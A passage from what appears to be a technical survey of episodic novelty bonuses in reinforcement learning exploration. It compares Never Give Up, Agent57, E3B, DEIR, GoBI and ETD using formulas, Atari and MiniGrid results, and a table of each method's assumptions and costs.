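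The television with a remote control shows the drawback of the same property. A perfect reachability network would give no bonus for any press of the button. In Never Give Up, however, the inverse dynamics model needs different vectors for different pictures, as in ICM, because the agent controls which picture appears. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, the first showing of a channel can therefore earn a bonus of about 9.9, as much as a new place in the maze. The second showing earns about 1, and each showing from the eleventh on earns 0.32.

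With ten channels, the agent can earn up to 99 from first showings in every episode, and little after that. Savinov and Lillicrap's argument that a finite set of pictures soon ends up in memory therefore applies here too, but the one-step argument does not. If every press brings fresh static, each pattern may get its own vector, and the agent could earn close to 9.9 per press until the episode ends.

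How close the vectors of two patterns are depends on details of the embedding that training does not determine. The classifier only has to detect that something changed, so the vectors might not need to be far apart. If they lie within 9% of the typical distance, the algorithm treats the patterns as the same state, and the bonus for static soon becomes very small. Never Give Up's experiments include no television of this kind, so these figures are predictions from the formula.

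### A bonus that never fades

The agent doesn't use the episodic bonus on its own. It multiplies it by a lifelong factor $\alpha_t$, which it computes from the RND prediction error and keeps between 1 and 5:

$$r_t^{i} = r_t^{\text{episodic}} \cdot \min\{\max\{\alpha_t, 1\}, 5\}, \qquad \alpha_t = 1 + \frac{\text{err}(x_t) - \mu_e}{\sigma_e}.$$

Here $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ are the running mean and standard deviation of the error. An average or below-average error leaves the episodic bonus unchanged. An error two standard deviations above the mean triples it, and the multiplier is capped at 5, which it reaches at four standard deviations above the mean.

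The factor cannot fall below 1, so lifelong novelty can raise the bonus but never remove it. The researchers wanted a permanent bonus because it keeps the agent travelling through familiar rooms to reach whatever lies beyond them.

The disadvantage is that an agent trained on the sum of task reward and bonus never learns to maximize the task reward alone. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues therefore trained a family of 32 policies in one network. Policy $i$ maximizes $r_t^e + \beta_i r_t^i$, with weights from $\beta_0 = 0$, which ignores the bonus, to 0.3. Most of the weights are close to 0 or 0.3. The discount factors also vary, from 0.997 for the task-driven policy to 0.99 for the most exploratory one, because task rewards can be far off while bonuses arrive at every step. The network takes the policy's index as an input. During training, 256 copies of the agent play in parallel, each with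 a fixed $\beta_i$. For the final test, the researchers switch exploration off by setting $\beta$ to 0.

The task-driven policy benefits from the others through the weights it shares with them. In the standard version, each policy trains only on its own experience. Taking half of the training data from other policies slightly lowered average performance on the hard exploration games.

Unlike the policy in Episodic Curiosity, Never Give Up's policy receives the previous bonus as an input and has a recurrent memory of the episode so far. In principle, it can therefore learn to choose where to go based on where it has already been.

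### Scores on Atari in 2020

The researchers tested the agent on 57 Atari games, with 35 billion frames of training per game and three training runs. Their baseline is R2D2, the distributed agent to which they added the bonus and the family of policies. The table gives average scores.

| Agent | Pitfall! | Montezuma's Revenge | Private Eye | Pong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 6,500 | 4,800 | 69,600 | 14.6 |
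| R2D2, no bonus | −3.5 | 2,300 | 32,500 | 20.9 |
| R2D2 with RND | −0.5 | 10,400 | 19,500 | 20.7 |
| Never Give Up, one policy, no RND | 15,200 | 3,000 | 40,600 | −8.1 |
| Never Give Up, one policy | 9,400 | 8,700 | 60,600 | −9.4 |
| Never Give Up, 32 policies | 8,400 | 10,400 | 100,000 | 19.6 |

Pitfall! is the best evidence for the episodic bonus. The full agent crosses 14 rooms before it meets its first reward and explores 46 rooms in an average episode. No earlier agent had achieved a positive score without human demonstrations, hand-made features or other privileged information, and R2D2 with RND stayed at about zero. The highest score, 15,200, came from the single policy without RND, but with a spread of ±9,400 over three runs it is not clear that this version is really better than the others. (The researchers suspect that RND does harm in this game, and name the on-screen timer as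 one possible reason.)

In Montezuma's Revenge, most of the gain comes from RND, the lifelong part of the bonus. The full agent scored 10,400, the same as R2D2 with RND alone. Without RND, the single policy scored 3,000, hardly more than R2D2 without any bonus.

In Private Eye, the only large rewards beyond a score of about 40,000 are two of roughly 30,000 points each, so the difference between 40,600 and 100,000 comes from finding just two more rewards. But only the large family of policies found them reliably. Agents with two or eight policies stayed near 40,000 in Private Eye and below zero in Pitfall!. Never Give Up argues that a smooth range of weights makes training more efficient. This may be because neighbouring policies then behave alike and can use the same features.

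The failure of the single policy in Pong shows why the family needs a member with $\beta = 0$. The 32-policy agent scored −8.4 when trained on the bonus alone. The single policy did no better, scoring −9.4, even though it received the task reward. With the same trained network, the full agent scored 19.6 when it played with a bonus weight of $\beta = 0$ and −9.7 when it played with $\beta = 0.3$.

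A likely explanation is that a quick win ends the game and stops the bonuses. Never Give Up's bonus is never negative, so an exploratory policy gains from prolonging the game. In Breakout, staying alive eventually produces a high score, so the agent trained without task reward still scored 383, against 30.5 for a human.

The full agent beat the human benchmark in 51 of the 57 games. Its median score was 1,354% of the human level (with random play as 0%), compared with 1,921% for R2D2. In some games it did far worse than R2D2. In Surround, where scores run from −10 to 10, R2D2 scored 9.8 and Never Give Up scored −9.6, about as bad as random play, even though it was playing with $\beta = 0$.

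### Agent57 and its successors

Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, suspected that Never Give Up's single network had trouble estimating two very different kinds of reward at once. They tested this in a room of 15 by 15 squares containing one coin. Taking the coin gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. A task-driven policy should go straight to the coin, whereas a bonus-driven policy should avoid it and visit every other square. The task-driven policy had more trouble solving the task as the weight of the bonus increased.

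Their remedy was to train two separate networks, one for the value of future task rewards and one for the value of future bonuses, and to add the two only when choosing an action:

$$Q = Q_e + \beta_j Q_i.$$

This change made the agent far less sensitive to the weight of the bonus and, by itself, raised the score in Surround from about −10 to 9.8. Surround resembles the room with the coin because beating the opponent earns a reward but also sends the player back to the start.

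Agent57 also uses a bandit algorithm (a method that learns from results which of several options to choose) to pick one of the 32 combinations of bonus weight and discount factor at the beginning of each episode, based on the task scores they have recently achieved. The agent therefore explores little in games that need little exploration. Agent57 trains its recurrent network on sequences of 160 steps instead of 80, and keeps the bonus itself unchanged, including the smaller $\epsilon$ of 0.0001.

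Agent57 was the first reinforcement learning agent to beat the human benchmark in all 57 games. It passed the benchmark in 51 of them within 5 billion frames and in the last game, Skiing, after 78 billion.

The same paper also tested R2D2 with no exploration bonus and a similar bandit that chose only the discount factor. This version beat the human benchmark in 54 games, missing only Pitfall!, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where Agent57 scored about 18,800, 9,400 and 79,700. The version without a bonus had a higher average over all games, at 5,462% of the human level against Agent57's 4,766%. The bonus got Agent57 past the benchmark in the three hardest exploration games, but it seems to have lowered scores overall in the others.

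Two years later, Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, reduced the 78 billion frames to 390 million. Their agent, MEME, keeps the Never Give Up bonus and a family of policies, though with 16 members and a maximum weight of 0.1. It trains every policy on the experience of all of them. It gives up Agent57's separate networks in favour of a common one with two outputs, and even a single output for the combined value worked about equally well. Separate networks were therefore one way to stabilize training, and other stabilizers can take their place. (Their formula for $\alpha_t$ lacks the added 1, so the multiplier rises above 1 only when the RND error is more than one standard deviation above the mean. Anyone who copies the bonus should check which version they have.)

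Kapturowski and colleagues also found a weakness in the embedding. They repeated their experiments with sticky actions, a setting in which the game ignores some of the agent's choices and repeats the previous action. The inverse dynamics model then trains on some wrong labels, because the recorded action is not always the one the game carried out. The researchers attribute a slight drop in average scores to these labels, though the agent still beat the human benchmark in all 57 games. In Pitfall!, the average fell from about 46,700 to 7,800, but scores varied enormously between runs in both settings.

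*Unlocking the Power of Representations in Long-term Novelty-based Exploration* (2023) replaces Never Give Up's episodic memory and RND with a single memory that groups similar embeddings into clusters and never resets their visit counts. It reports better results than Never Give Up and attributes them to measuring lifelong novelty on learned embeddings instead of the raw images that RND uses.

*BYOL-Explore* (2022) goes back to prediction error. It exceeded human scores in eight of the ten hardest exploration games on Atari, and a larger version in all ten, compared with six for RND and five for an agent without a bonus. These games can therefore be solved without an episodic memory. But a game such as Montezuma's Revenge has the same rooms in every episode, so results on Atari are a weak guide to contextual tasks.

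## Choosing how to compare a state with the memory

Episodic Curiosity and Never Give Up both fill a memory during the episode, but they differ mainly in how they compare a new observation with the stored ones. Later work proposed other comparisons and tested most of them on contextual tasks. The usual test is MiniGrid, a collection of small two-dimensional worlds in which the agent normally sees a square of 7 by 7 cells and receives a reward only when it completes the task. In the harder levels, it must find keys, open doors and move obstacles in the right order.

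### Counting exact visits

The simplest comparison checks whether the agent has been in exactly the same state earlier in the episode. Write $N_e(s)$ for the number of visits to state $s$ in the current episode, including the present one. Three methods for contextual tasks use this count as part of a larger formula:

| Method | Bonus for moving from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ |
|---|---|
| RIDE | $\lVert\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_t)\rVert \cdot 1/\sqrt{N_e(s_{t+1})}$ |
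| NovelD | $\max\{b_{\text{RND}}(s_{t+1}) - c\, b_{\text{RND}}(s_t),\, 0\}$ if $N_e(s_{t+1}) = 1$, otherwise 0 |
| AGAC | $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{adv}}) + c/\sqrt{N_e(s_{t+1})}$ |

RIDE rewards actions that change the embedding a lot. NovelD rewards steps into states where the RND error is higher than in the previous state. AGAC rewards the policy $\pi$ for differing from a second policy, $\pi_{\text{adv}}$, that learns to imitate it. $c$ is a constant in each formula that uses it.

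Without the count, an agent could exploit RIDE by stepping back and forth between two neighbouring states. If their embeddings are a distance of 1 apart, a hundred steps earn a total bonus of 100. With the count, the same hundred steps earn about 25, and the bonus per step keeps shrinking. NovelD's stricter rule gives no bonus after the first visit to each state.

Henaff, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses*, tested how much the count contributes by removing it. Without it, all three methods failed to learn on the first MiniGrid level they show. On other levels, the methods either failed or learned much more slowly, as RIDE did in one obstructed maze. This was surprising because the count had looked like a minor addition. The original RIDE and NovelD papers say only that the count stops the agent from going back and forth, as Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu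 (2023) note in *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs*.

But the count is not enough by itself. In *Episodic Novelty Through Temporal Distance*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an agent on NovelD's first-visit rule alone. It did fairly well on some MiniGrid levels but still much worse than the full NovelD.

An exact count relies on states repeating. This happens in MiniGrid but not with camera images, where even a visible clock can make every state unique. An exact count may also require information that the agent doesn't have. *Go Beyond Imagination* (Fu, Peng and Lee, 2023) points out that RIDE and NovelD count the complete state of the MiniGrid world rather than the part the agent sees.

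### An ellipse in place of counts

Henaff and colleagues designed E3B to extend the count to states that never repeat exactly. Its formula follows from writing ordinary counts as a matrix.

Suppose that a world has $n$ states and that the embedding $\phi(s)$ of each is one-hot, a vector with a 1 in the state's own position and 0 everywhere else. The product $\phi(s)\phi(s)^\top$ is then a matrix with a single 1 on its diagonal. Adding up these matrices over the episode gives a diagonal matrix of visit counts. Its inverse contains $1/N$ for each state, and multiplying by $\phi(s)$ on both sides picks out the entry for $s$. A state with no visits would make the inverse impossible, so E3B adds a small constant $\lambda$ to every diagonal entry:

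$$C_{t-1} = \lambda I + \sum_{i<t} \phi_i \phi_i^\top,$$

where $I$ has 1s on its diagonal and 0s elsewhere, and $\phi_i$ is short for $\phi(s_i)$. The bonus for the current state is then

$$b(s_t) = \phi_t^\top C_{t-1}^{-1}\, \phi_t.$$

For one-hot states, the bonus is $1/(N + \lambda)$, where $N$ is the number of earlier visits. The experiments use $\lambda = 0.1$, so the bonus is 10 on the first visit, 0.91 on the second and 0.48 on the third. After the first visit, the bonus is close to $1/N$, which falls faster than RIDE's $1/\sqrt{N}$.

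The formula also works with vectors that are not one-hot. E3B applies it to an embedding of typically 256 to 1,024 numbers, taken from an inverse dynamics model as in Never Give Up. The embeddings of states with equal bonuses lie on an ellipsoid that is longer in the directions the agent has visited often.

As a two-dimensional example, let $\lambda = 0.1$ and suppose the agent has been in state $(1, 0)$ ten times and in state $(0, 1)$ once. Then $C$ has 10.1 and 1.1 on its diagonal, and the bonus for a state $(x, y)$ is $x^2/10.1 + y^2/1.1$.

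| Next state | Earlier visits | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0)$ | 10 | 0.10 |
| $(0, 1)$ | 1 | 0.91 |
| $(0.7, 0.7)$ | 0 | 0.49 |
| $(2, 0)$ | 0 | 0.40 |
| $(-1, 0)$ | 0 | 0.10 |

The last three states are all new, yet each earns a smaller bonus than a second visit to $(0, 1)$, because E3B measures how familiar a state's direction is. It gives $(-1, 0)$ the same low bonus as $(1, 0)$, even though the two are far apart. Never Give Up would find no near neighbours at $(-1, 0)$ and treat it as new. Two unrelated states are much less likely to share a direction when there are hundreds of dimensions, so the embedding needs many dimensions for E3B's comparison to work well.

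The ellipse also replaces the list of stored states. E3B keeps a single $n \times n$ matrix, however long the episode. Inverting it from scratch at each step would be slow, but the inverse can be updated directly. With $u = C_{t-1}^{-1}\phi_t$,

$$C_t^{-1} = C_{t-1}^{-1} - \frac{u u^\top}{1 + b(s_t)}.$$

At the start of an episode, each diagonal entry of the inverse is $1/\lambda = 10$. A visit to $(1, 0)$ earns a bonus of 10 and gives $u = (10, 0)$. The update then lowers the first diagonal entry by $100/11$ to 0.91, which is the bonus for a second visit. Henaff and colleagues found this update about three times as fast as full inversion. Training with E3B still took 1.5 to 2 times as long as with the other methods, because their code ran the embedding network an extra time on the slower processor.

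### What E3B achieved

The main test was MiniHack, a set of tasks built on the dungeon game NetHack. The researchers chose nine navigation tasks and seven that require a skill, such as picking up a wand and using it. They trained agents for 50 million steps with five random seeds. Over all 16 tasks, E3B clearly outperformed ICM, RND, RIDE and several versions of NovelD.

The versions of NovelD show what an automatic comparison is worth. When NovelD counted only the agent's position, it did very well on navigation but failed on every skill task. When it counted only the text messages of the game, it did very well on the skill tasks and poorly on navigation. E3B did well on both kinds without anyone choosing a feature for it. (For the skill tasks, the researchers had to restrict all methods to the useful actions, since none made progress with the full set of 78.)

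The choice of embedding matters, and so does resetting the memory each episode. Performance fell significantly when Henaff and colleagues used a random embedding or the policy's own, and when they computed the ellipse over all of training instead of one episode. The value of $\lambda$ matters less, as results did not differ significantly between 0.01 and 1.

The other two tests are less informative about the comparison itself. In VizDoom, E3B solved both sparse-reward versions of the task, but so did RIDE and ICM, and the map is the same in every episode. These experiments show that E3B can work from images. The weight of the bonus can also vary greatly between tasks. The researchers settled on 0.000003 in VizDoom and 1 in MiniHack, where they also divided the bonus by its running standard deviation.

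Habitat, a simulator of real indoor spaces, is a better test of exploration. The agents trained for 225 million steps on the bonus alone, then explored buildings they had not seen. Coverage was the share of the floor area that came into the agent's line of sight. E3B covered significantly more than ICM, RND or NovelD over three training runs. NovelD was at a disadvantage, though, because counting whole images was too slow. Its count used a thousandth of each image together with the agent's coordinates and compass heading.

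### Comparing the change with the history

A new observation may look unfamiliar because the agent did something or because the world changed by itself. Wan, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *DEIR*, try to reward only the part that depends on the action. For each remembered observation $o_i$, they start from the product

$$J = D \cdot I(D;\, a_t \mid s_t, s_i),$$

where $D$ is the distance between $o_i$ and the next observation $o_{t+1}$. The second factor is the mutual information between that distance and the action, which measures how much knowing the action helps to predict the distance. If noise alone determines the distance, this factor is zero.

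Nobody can compute $J$ directly from images, so the paper simplifies it in three steps:

1. It assumes a deterministic environment. Knowing the action then fixes $D$ exactly, and the information depends on how unlikely that value of $D$ was before the action was known.
2. It assumes that, without knowledge of the action, $D$ follows an exponential distribution whose mean is the distance between the underlying states $s_t$ and $s_i$. This gives $\log \text{dist}(s_t, s_i) + D/\text{dist}(s_t, s_i)$, plus a constant.
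3. It drops the logarithm, multiplies by $D$ and takes the smallest value over the memory.

The resulting bonus is

$$r_t^i = \min_{i < t} \frac{\text{dist}(e_i^{\text{obs}}, e_{t+1}^{\text{obs}})^2}{\text{dist}(e_i^{\text{traj}}, e_t^{\text{traj}}) + \epsilon}.$$

Here $e^{\text{obs}}$ is the embedding of one observation and $e^{\text{traj}}$ is the embedding of everything the agent has observed up to that step. Suppose the next view is a distance of 2 from a remembered one. The ratio is 4 if the two histories are a distance of 1 apart, and 1 if they are a distance of 4 apart. The agent therefore earns the most when a single step brings it to a view far from those it remembers with similar histories.

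The derivation has two weaknesses, so the case for the final formula has to come from experiments. The derivation is meant to separate the agent's contribution from randomness, but its first step assumes that there is no randomness. Wan and colleagues also call the formula a lower bound on $J$, but dropping the logarithm does not guarantee a lower bound, because the logarithm is negative for distances below 1.

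Both embeddings come from a classifier. It receives an observation, an action and a second observation, and predicts whether the second observation really came next or was drawn from a store of recent ones. To do this well, the network has to learn what actions lead to. It includes a recurrent part, so it can also record events such as picking up a key. DEIR's embeddings gave the best predictions of whether the agent had the key and how far it was from the door. Those of an inverse dynamics model did worse, perhaps because it can infer the action from two observations without information about earlier events.

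This training should discourage the network from encoding static that changes at every step, because the static doesn't help to detect a fake. But if a television has a remote control and the picture changed without the agent pressing the button, the second observation must be a fake, so encoding the picture helps the network to detect fakes.

DEIR performed about as well as older methods on easy MiniGrid levels and learned faster on harder ones. In the largest obstructed maze, it needed about 70% as many frames as NovelD. It also lost less performance when Wan and colleagues reduced the view to 3 by 3 cells or made obstacles invisible. In four ProcGen video games, which generate a new level for each episode, it matched or beat the other bonuses. In a level that combined a small view, noise and invisible obstacles, removing the division by the history distance or replacing the classifier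 with an inverse dynamics model significantly reduced performance.

DEIR is sensitive to the length of the episode. In a chain of 30 rooms, it worked well with limits of 500 to 2,000 steps but less well with 300 or 5,000. The researchers suggest that in very long episodes the agent collects too little of the bonus in the later steps.

### Counting the places within reach

Fu and colleagues' method, GoBI, stores places that the agent has not visited but could easily visit. It uses a world model, a network that predicts the next observation from the current one and an action.

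1. Predict the observations that various actions would lead to in the next $k$ steps.
2. Convert the current observation and the predictions into short codes, and add any new codes to the episodic memory.
3. Take the growth of the memory, $m_{t+1} - m_t$, as the episodic bonus.
4. Multiply it by a lifelong bonus, which on MiniGrid is $1/\sqrt{N(o_{t+1})}$, where $N$ counts visits over all of training.

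An agent at a junction can reach more new places than an agent in a corridor, so it earns a larger bonus. When Fu and colleagues replaced the number of new entries with a yes-or-no test for new entries, performance dropped sharply. They argue that an agent rewarded this way gains by adding only a few entries at a time, for instance by walking around the edge of a room instead of through the middle.

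On MiniGrid, GoBI's world model trained on 100,000 steps of random play, then predicted one step ahead for each of the seven actions. GoBI learned faster than NovelD, RIDE and RND on all 12 levels, and about three times as fast as NovelD on one of the obstructed mazes. It has some advantages apart from its formula, because its world model receives a panorama of four views and the researchers tuned how quickly the bonus fades for different levels.

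Better predictions would help further. The agent learned faster when it used the environment's true dynamics instead of the world model, and looking further ahead generally sped up learning more. With the learned model, looking two steps ahead worked better than looking one step ahead, but a third step brought no clear gain. The extra predictions also take time, so 10 million steps of training took 10.7 hours, compared with 5.5 for NovelD.

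### When a dead end is worth checking

Fu and colleagues argue that Episodic Curiosity can reward wasted steps. Suppose an agent stands at the entrance to a dead end and can see that it is empty. The far end is more than $k$ steps from anything in memory, so Episodic Curiosity gives the agent a bonus for walking there. They argue that GoBI avoids this waste because the agent can predict what the dead end contains.

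The objection is correct about the formula. In the idealized corridor from earlier, with a perfect network and $k = 5$, an agent earns 0.03 more for every six steps into new territory than it would by standing still. It therefore earns an extra 0.15 walking into an alley 30 steps deep and nothing extra walking out. It would earn an extra 0.30 over the same 60 steps in an open corridor, so an agent that could plan ahead would take the corridor first. But it would still prefer the alley to a place it had already explored.

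Whether the walk is a waste depends on what the agent can know from the entrance. In the DMLab mazes with distant goals, Savinov and colleagues' agent earned 24.7 per episode of 1,800 steps, or about 0.8 in 60 steps. Since the goal is worth 10, the walk is worthwhile if the chance that the goal is at the end of the alley is more than about 8%. That chance is zero if the agent can see the whole alley and the goal isn't there, but it may be well above 8% if the alley bends or the goal could be inside a closed box. In MiniHack's Corridors task, used in Henaff and colleagues' 2023 study, the agent will probably have to explore several dead ends before it finds the exit.

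Episodic Curiosity gives the same bonus in all these cases because its network estimates how far the agent would have to walk, not what it has already seen. GoBI does better when the current view shows enough to predict what the agent would find. Otherwise, its world model may predict wrongly. The real view is then missing from memory, so the agent gets some bonus on arrival and can still learn to check places that often hold surprises.

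GoBI's protection is also more limited than the argument implies. When GoBI predicts one step ahead, an agent at the alley's entrance has only the next few views in memory. Each step into the alley can add another view, unless it looks the same as an earlier one, so a long alley with varied walls would earn a bonus from GoBI too.

The evidence from trained agents is hard to interpret. Fu and colleagues show maps in which a GoBI agent soon stops entering an empty room, while a NovelD agent still enters it after 11 million steps. But GoBI's lifelong factor could produce the same behaviour, since empty rooms look alike from one episode to the next. Without that factor, GoBI did poorly on the large levels of the same type.

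Their maps of Episodic Curiosity show an agent that prefers the corners of rooms, as the objection predicts. However, the maps come from their own version of the method, which failed to learn the task. Jiang and colleagues later got relatively good results from Episodic Curiosity on MiniGrid.

The storage threshold may have been part of the problem. In Fu and colleagues' version, the agent sometimes stayed in a corner that was unfamiliar enough to earn a bonus but not unfamiliar enough to be stored in memory. This can happen whenever the storage threshold is above zero, as in the variant with $\beta = 1$ and a threshold of $0.5\alpha$. It can't happen in the original DMLab settings, where the agent stores every observation that earns a positive bonus.

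### Learning a distance in steps

A reachability network gives a yes-or-no answer, but Jiang and colleagues argue that an agent needs a distance. They illustrate the difference in SpiralMaze, a single winding path on a 17-by-17 grid. They collected 100 random walks of 50 steps, trained three kinds of comparison on them, and mapped each one's estimate of the distance from a fixed starting cell to every cell.

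Distances between inverse-dynamics embeddings, as in Never Give Up and E3B, did not rise smoothly along the path. The reachability classifier identified the cells near the start but gave most of the others similar scores. This is because training with $k = 5$ labels cells 30 and 130 steps away both as "far", so the best output for both is close to 0. More data would not help, because the labels don't show which cell is farther. Jiang and colleagues' own method, Episodic Novelty through Temporal Distance (ETD), ranked the cells almost exactly in order of true distance.

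ETD uses the successor distance, which Myers and colleagues introduced in 2024. Start in state $x$, follow the policy $\pi$, and stop after a random number of steps, where stopping after $k$ steps has probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^k$. Let $p_\gamma^\pi(y \mid x)$ be the probability of being in $y$ at that moment. The distance from $x$ to $y$ is

$$d(x, y) = \log \frac{p_\gamma^\pi(y \mid y)}{p_\gamma^\pi(y \mid x)} = -\log \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{H(x, y)}\big],$$

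where $H(x, y)$ is the number of steps until the agent first reaches $y$ from $x$. If that number is always the same, the distance is simply $H \log(1/\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, ten steps give 0.10 and a hundred give 1.01. If the agent takes ten steps half the time and a hundred the other half, the distance is 0.45, which corresponds to 45 steps and not the average of 55, so short routes count for more.

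Unlike a reachability label, the distance from one state to another may differ from the distance back. The distance is infinite if the agent can never get from the first state to the second. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, a symmetric version of the distance performed almost identically.

ETD learns the distance by contrastive learning, which trains a network to tell pairs that belong together from pairs that don't. From recorded episodes, take a batch of $B$ pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, where $y_i$ is a state that followed $x_i$ after a random number of steps. The network gives every combination a score

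$$f(x, y) = c(y) - d(x, y),$$

and training minimizes

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{B} \left[\log \frac{e^{f(x_i, y_i)}}{\sum_j e^{f(x_i, y_j)}} + \log \frac{e^{f(x_i, y_i)}}{\sum_j e^{f(x_j, y_i)}}\right].$$

The first term is small when the network picks out the true successor of $x_i$ from all the $y$'s in the batch, and the second is small when it picks out the true predecessor of $y_i$. (The paper's main text omits the minus sign, but the appendix includes it.) With enough data, the best score is the logarithm of the ratio between $p_\gamma^\pi(y \mid x)$ and the overall frequency of $y$. The term $c(y)$ absorbs everything that depends on $y$ alone, and what remains is the successor distance. After training, the agent discards $c$ and uses $d$.

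The bonus is the distance from the nearest earlier state of the episode:

$$b(s_t) = \min_{k < t} d(s_k, s_t).$$

In the researchers' comparison, the minimum did better than a percentile like the one in Episodic Curiosity.

### What the minimum over memory measures

ETD stores every state, including the previous one, so the bonus can never exceed the distance from the previous state to the current one. If $d$ were the length of the shortest path, every new state would earn the same small bonus and revisited states would earn none. This is NovelD's first-visit rule without the RND part. The ability to rank distant cells in SpiralMaze would then not affect the bonus.

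The successor distance avoids this because it depends on what the policy usually does. Suppose an agent in front of a door goes through it 5% of the time and otherwise wanders off and rarely comes back. The distance to the other side is about $-\log(0.05 \times 0.99) = 3.0$. A step that the policy always takes has a distance of 0.01, so going through the door counts as much as 300 such steps. The bonus is therefore large for new states that the agent rarely reaches from where it was. As the agent learns to use the door, the distance shrinks, so the bonus declines over training even though the memory covers only one episode.

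The same property matters for the television, because exactly the same static almost never appears twice, so the formula makes every new pattern extremely far away. A network can't learn a separate distance for a pattern it sees only once, which could protect the agent. But with a remote-controlled television, two states that show the same pattern are probably close together in time, so contrastive training encourages the network to use the picture, just as reachability training does.

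### Results for temporal distance

Jiang and colleagues compared ETD with seven alternatives on eight difficult MiniGrid levels, using five training runs each. ETD learned fastest overall. In the largest obstructed maze, it came close to the best possible performance within 20 million steps, about half as many as NovelD needed. DEIR, E3B and Episodic Curiosity all did relatively well, while Never Give Up did poorly and RND achieved almost nothing. When the researchers replaced only ETD's learned distance, performance changed little in a simple level with one key and one door. In a more complicated maze, temporal distance beat both inverse-dynamics and DEIR-style embeddings.

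They also tested ETD on images. Crafter is a two-dimensional survival game with 22 achievements, such as collecting food and making tools, and MiniWorld generates 3D mazes that the agent sees in first person. In both, ETD matched or outperformed DEIR, NovelD and PPO without a bonus. This result is weaker than the one on MiniGrid. They also didn't compare ETD with E3B or Episodic Curiosity here, which would have shown whether the distance itself is what helps with images.

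Each of these methods performed best in the paper that introduced it, and the papers use different learning algorithms and amounts of tuning. Episodic Curiosity failed in one group's MiniGrid experiments and worked in another's. Jiang and colleagues could not fully reproduce DEIR's published result in the largest maze, but they report that ETD learned twice as fast as even the published version. The methods' assumptions and the resources they require are therefore a firmer basis for choosing between them than small differences in learning speed.

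| Comparison | Low bonus when | Main assumption | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact count (part of RIDE, NovelD, AGAC) | the same state has occurred before | states repeat exactly | a table lookup |
| Reachability network (Episodic Curiosity) | most stored states look far, but enough look near to raise the percentile | the network recognizes nearby states it has not seen | training took 1.84 times as long as with PPO alone |
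| Nearest neighbours (Never Give Up) | several stored vectors are close | distances between controllable states are meaningful | a search through up to 30,000 vectors |
| Ellipse (E3B) | the direction of the vector is familiar | the embedding has enough dimensions to keep different states apart | one $n \times n$ matrix; 1.5 to 2 times the training time of other bonuses |
| Change relative to history (DEIR) | a stored view is similar, or the histories differ a lot | the environment is deterministic (in the derivation) | a recurrent classifier and two distances per stored step |
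| Growth of the reachable set (GoBI) | the memory already contains the predicted views | a world model can predict nearby views | about twice the training time of NovelD |
| Temporal distance (ETD) | the policy easily gets there from a stored state | the agent can get from any state to any other | a distance network applied to every stored state |

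## Choosing how far back novelty is judged: this episode, all of training, or both

Besides a way to compare observations, the agent needs a rule for which past observations to compare new ones with. E3B and ETD use only those from the current episode, RND uses those from all of training, and NovelD and GoBI use both.

Emptying the memory after each episode makes a new maze count as novel, but it also lets the agent earn the same bonus for repeating the same walk in every episode. Suppose a building has an east wing and a west wing of equal size, and an episode is long enough to explore only one of them. An episodic bonus is the same for exploring either wing, even if the agent has gone east in every episode so far and has never seen the west wing.

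### One map or many

In their 2023 study, Henaff and colleagues measured both effects with two bonuses based on how often the agent had visited its current map coordinates. The lifelong bonus is $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of visits to those coordinates over all of training. The episodic bonus is 1 on the first visit in an episode and 0 after that. The main task was a version of MiniHack's MultiRoom in which the agent must cross six rooms to reach a goal. The walls are lava, and touching them ends the episode. The agent is rewarded only for reaching the goal, and agents without a bonus scored close to 0.

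The researchers varied the number of different maps from which each episode drew. The scores are averages over five training runs.

| Number of maps | Lifelong bonus | Episodic bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 ± 0.00 | 0.83 ± 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.59 ± 0.32 | 0.92 ± 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.23 ± 0.39 | 0.98 ± 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.02 ± 0.06 | 0.78 ± 0.17 |
| Unlimited | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.87 ± 0.10 |

The lifelong count adds up visits from all maps. If the agent has stood at a pair of coordinates 10,000 times on other maps, it gets a bonus of only 0.01 for going there on this one, even though the goal may be there this time. Ten maps were enough to make the lifelong bonus useless, although the agent trained for 50 million steps, long enough to see each map many times. The episodic scores vary without a clear trend.

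The same thing happened in two variants of the task. When the rooms had locked doors, the score with the lifelong bonus fell from 0.72 on one map to −0.23 on unlimited maps, while the score with the episodic bonus went from 0.95 to 0.93. When monsters roamed the rooms, the score fell from 0.99 to 0.00 with the lifelong bonus and from 0.76 to 0.75 with the episodic bonus.

### The wrong corridor

A simple example from the same study shows how an episodic bonus can fail. An agent starts at the entrance to $M$ corridors, each $T$ steps long, and only one has a reward at its end. The map is the same in every episode. Each episode lasts $T$ steps, so the agent can reach the end of only one corridor per episode.

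In an environment with five corridors of 50 steps each, only one of which leads to the reward, the episodic bonus is 50 for walking to the end of any corridor. An agent that has settled on one therefore has no reason to try another, and its chance of having settled on the right one is 1/5, or $1/M$ for $M$ corridors. With the lifelong bonus, the hundredth walk down the same corridor gives only $50/\sqrt{100} = 5$, while the first walk down a different one gives 50. The agent therefore tries other corridors and eventually reaches the one with the reward.

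The $1/M$ figure applies to agents that already maximize the bonus. Early in training, while its actions are still fairly random, a real agent might find the right corridor before its behavior settles. The result also depends on episode length. In $9T$ steps, the agent could walk down four corridors and back, then down the fifth. Its episodic bonus would total 250, five times the bonus for a single corridor, and it would find the reward every time.

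Henaff and colleagues tested the argument on one fixed map of MiniHack's Corridors task. The lifelong bonus scored 0.96 ± 0.03 and the episodic bonus 0.10 ± 0.68. The episodic bonus's results varied widely between training runs, as one would expect if success depends on which way an agent happens to settle.

### When what is worth reaching stays the same

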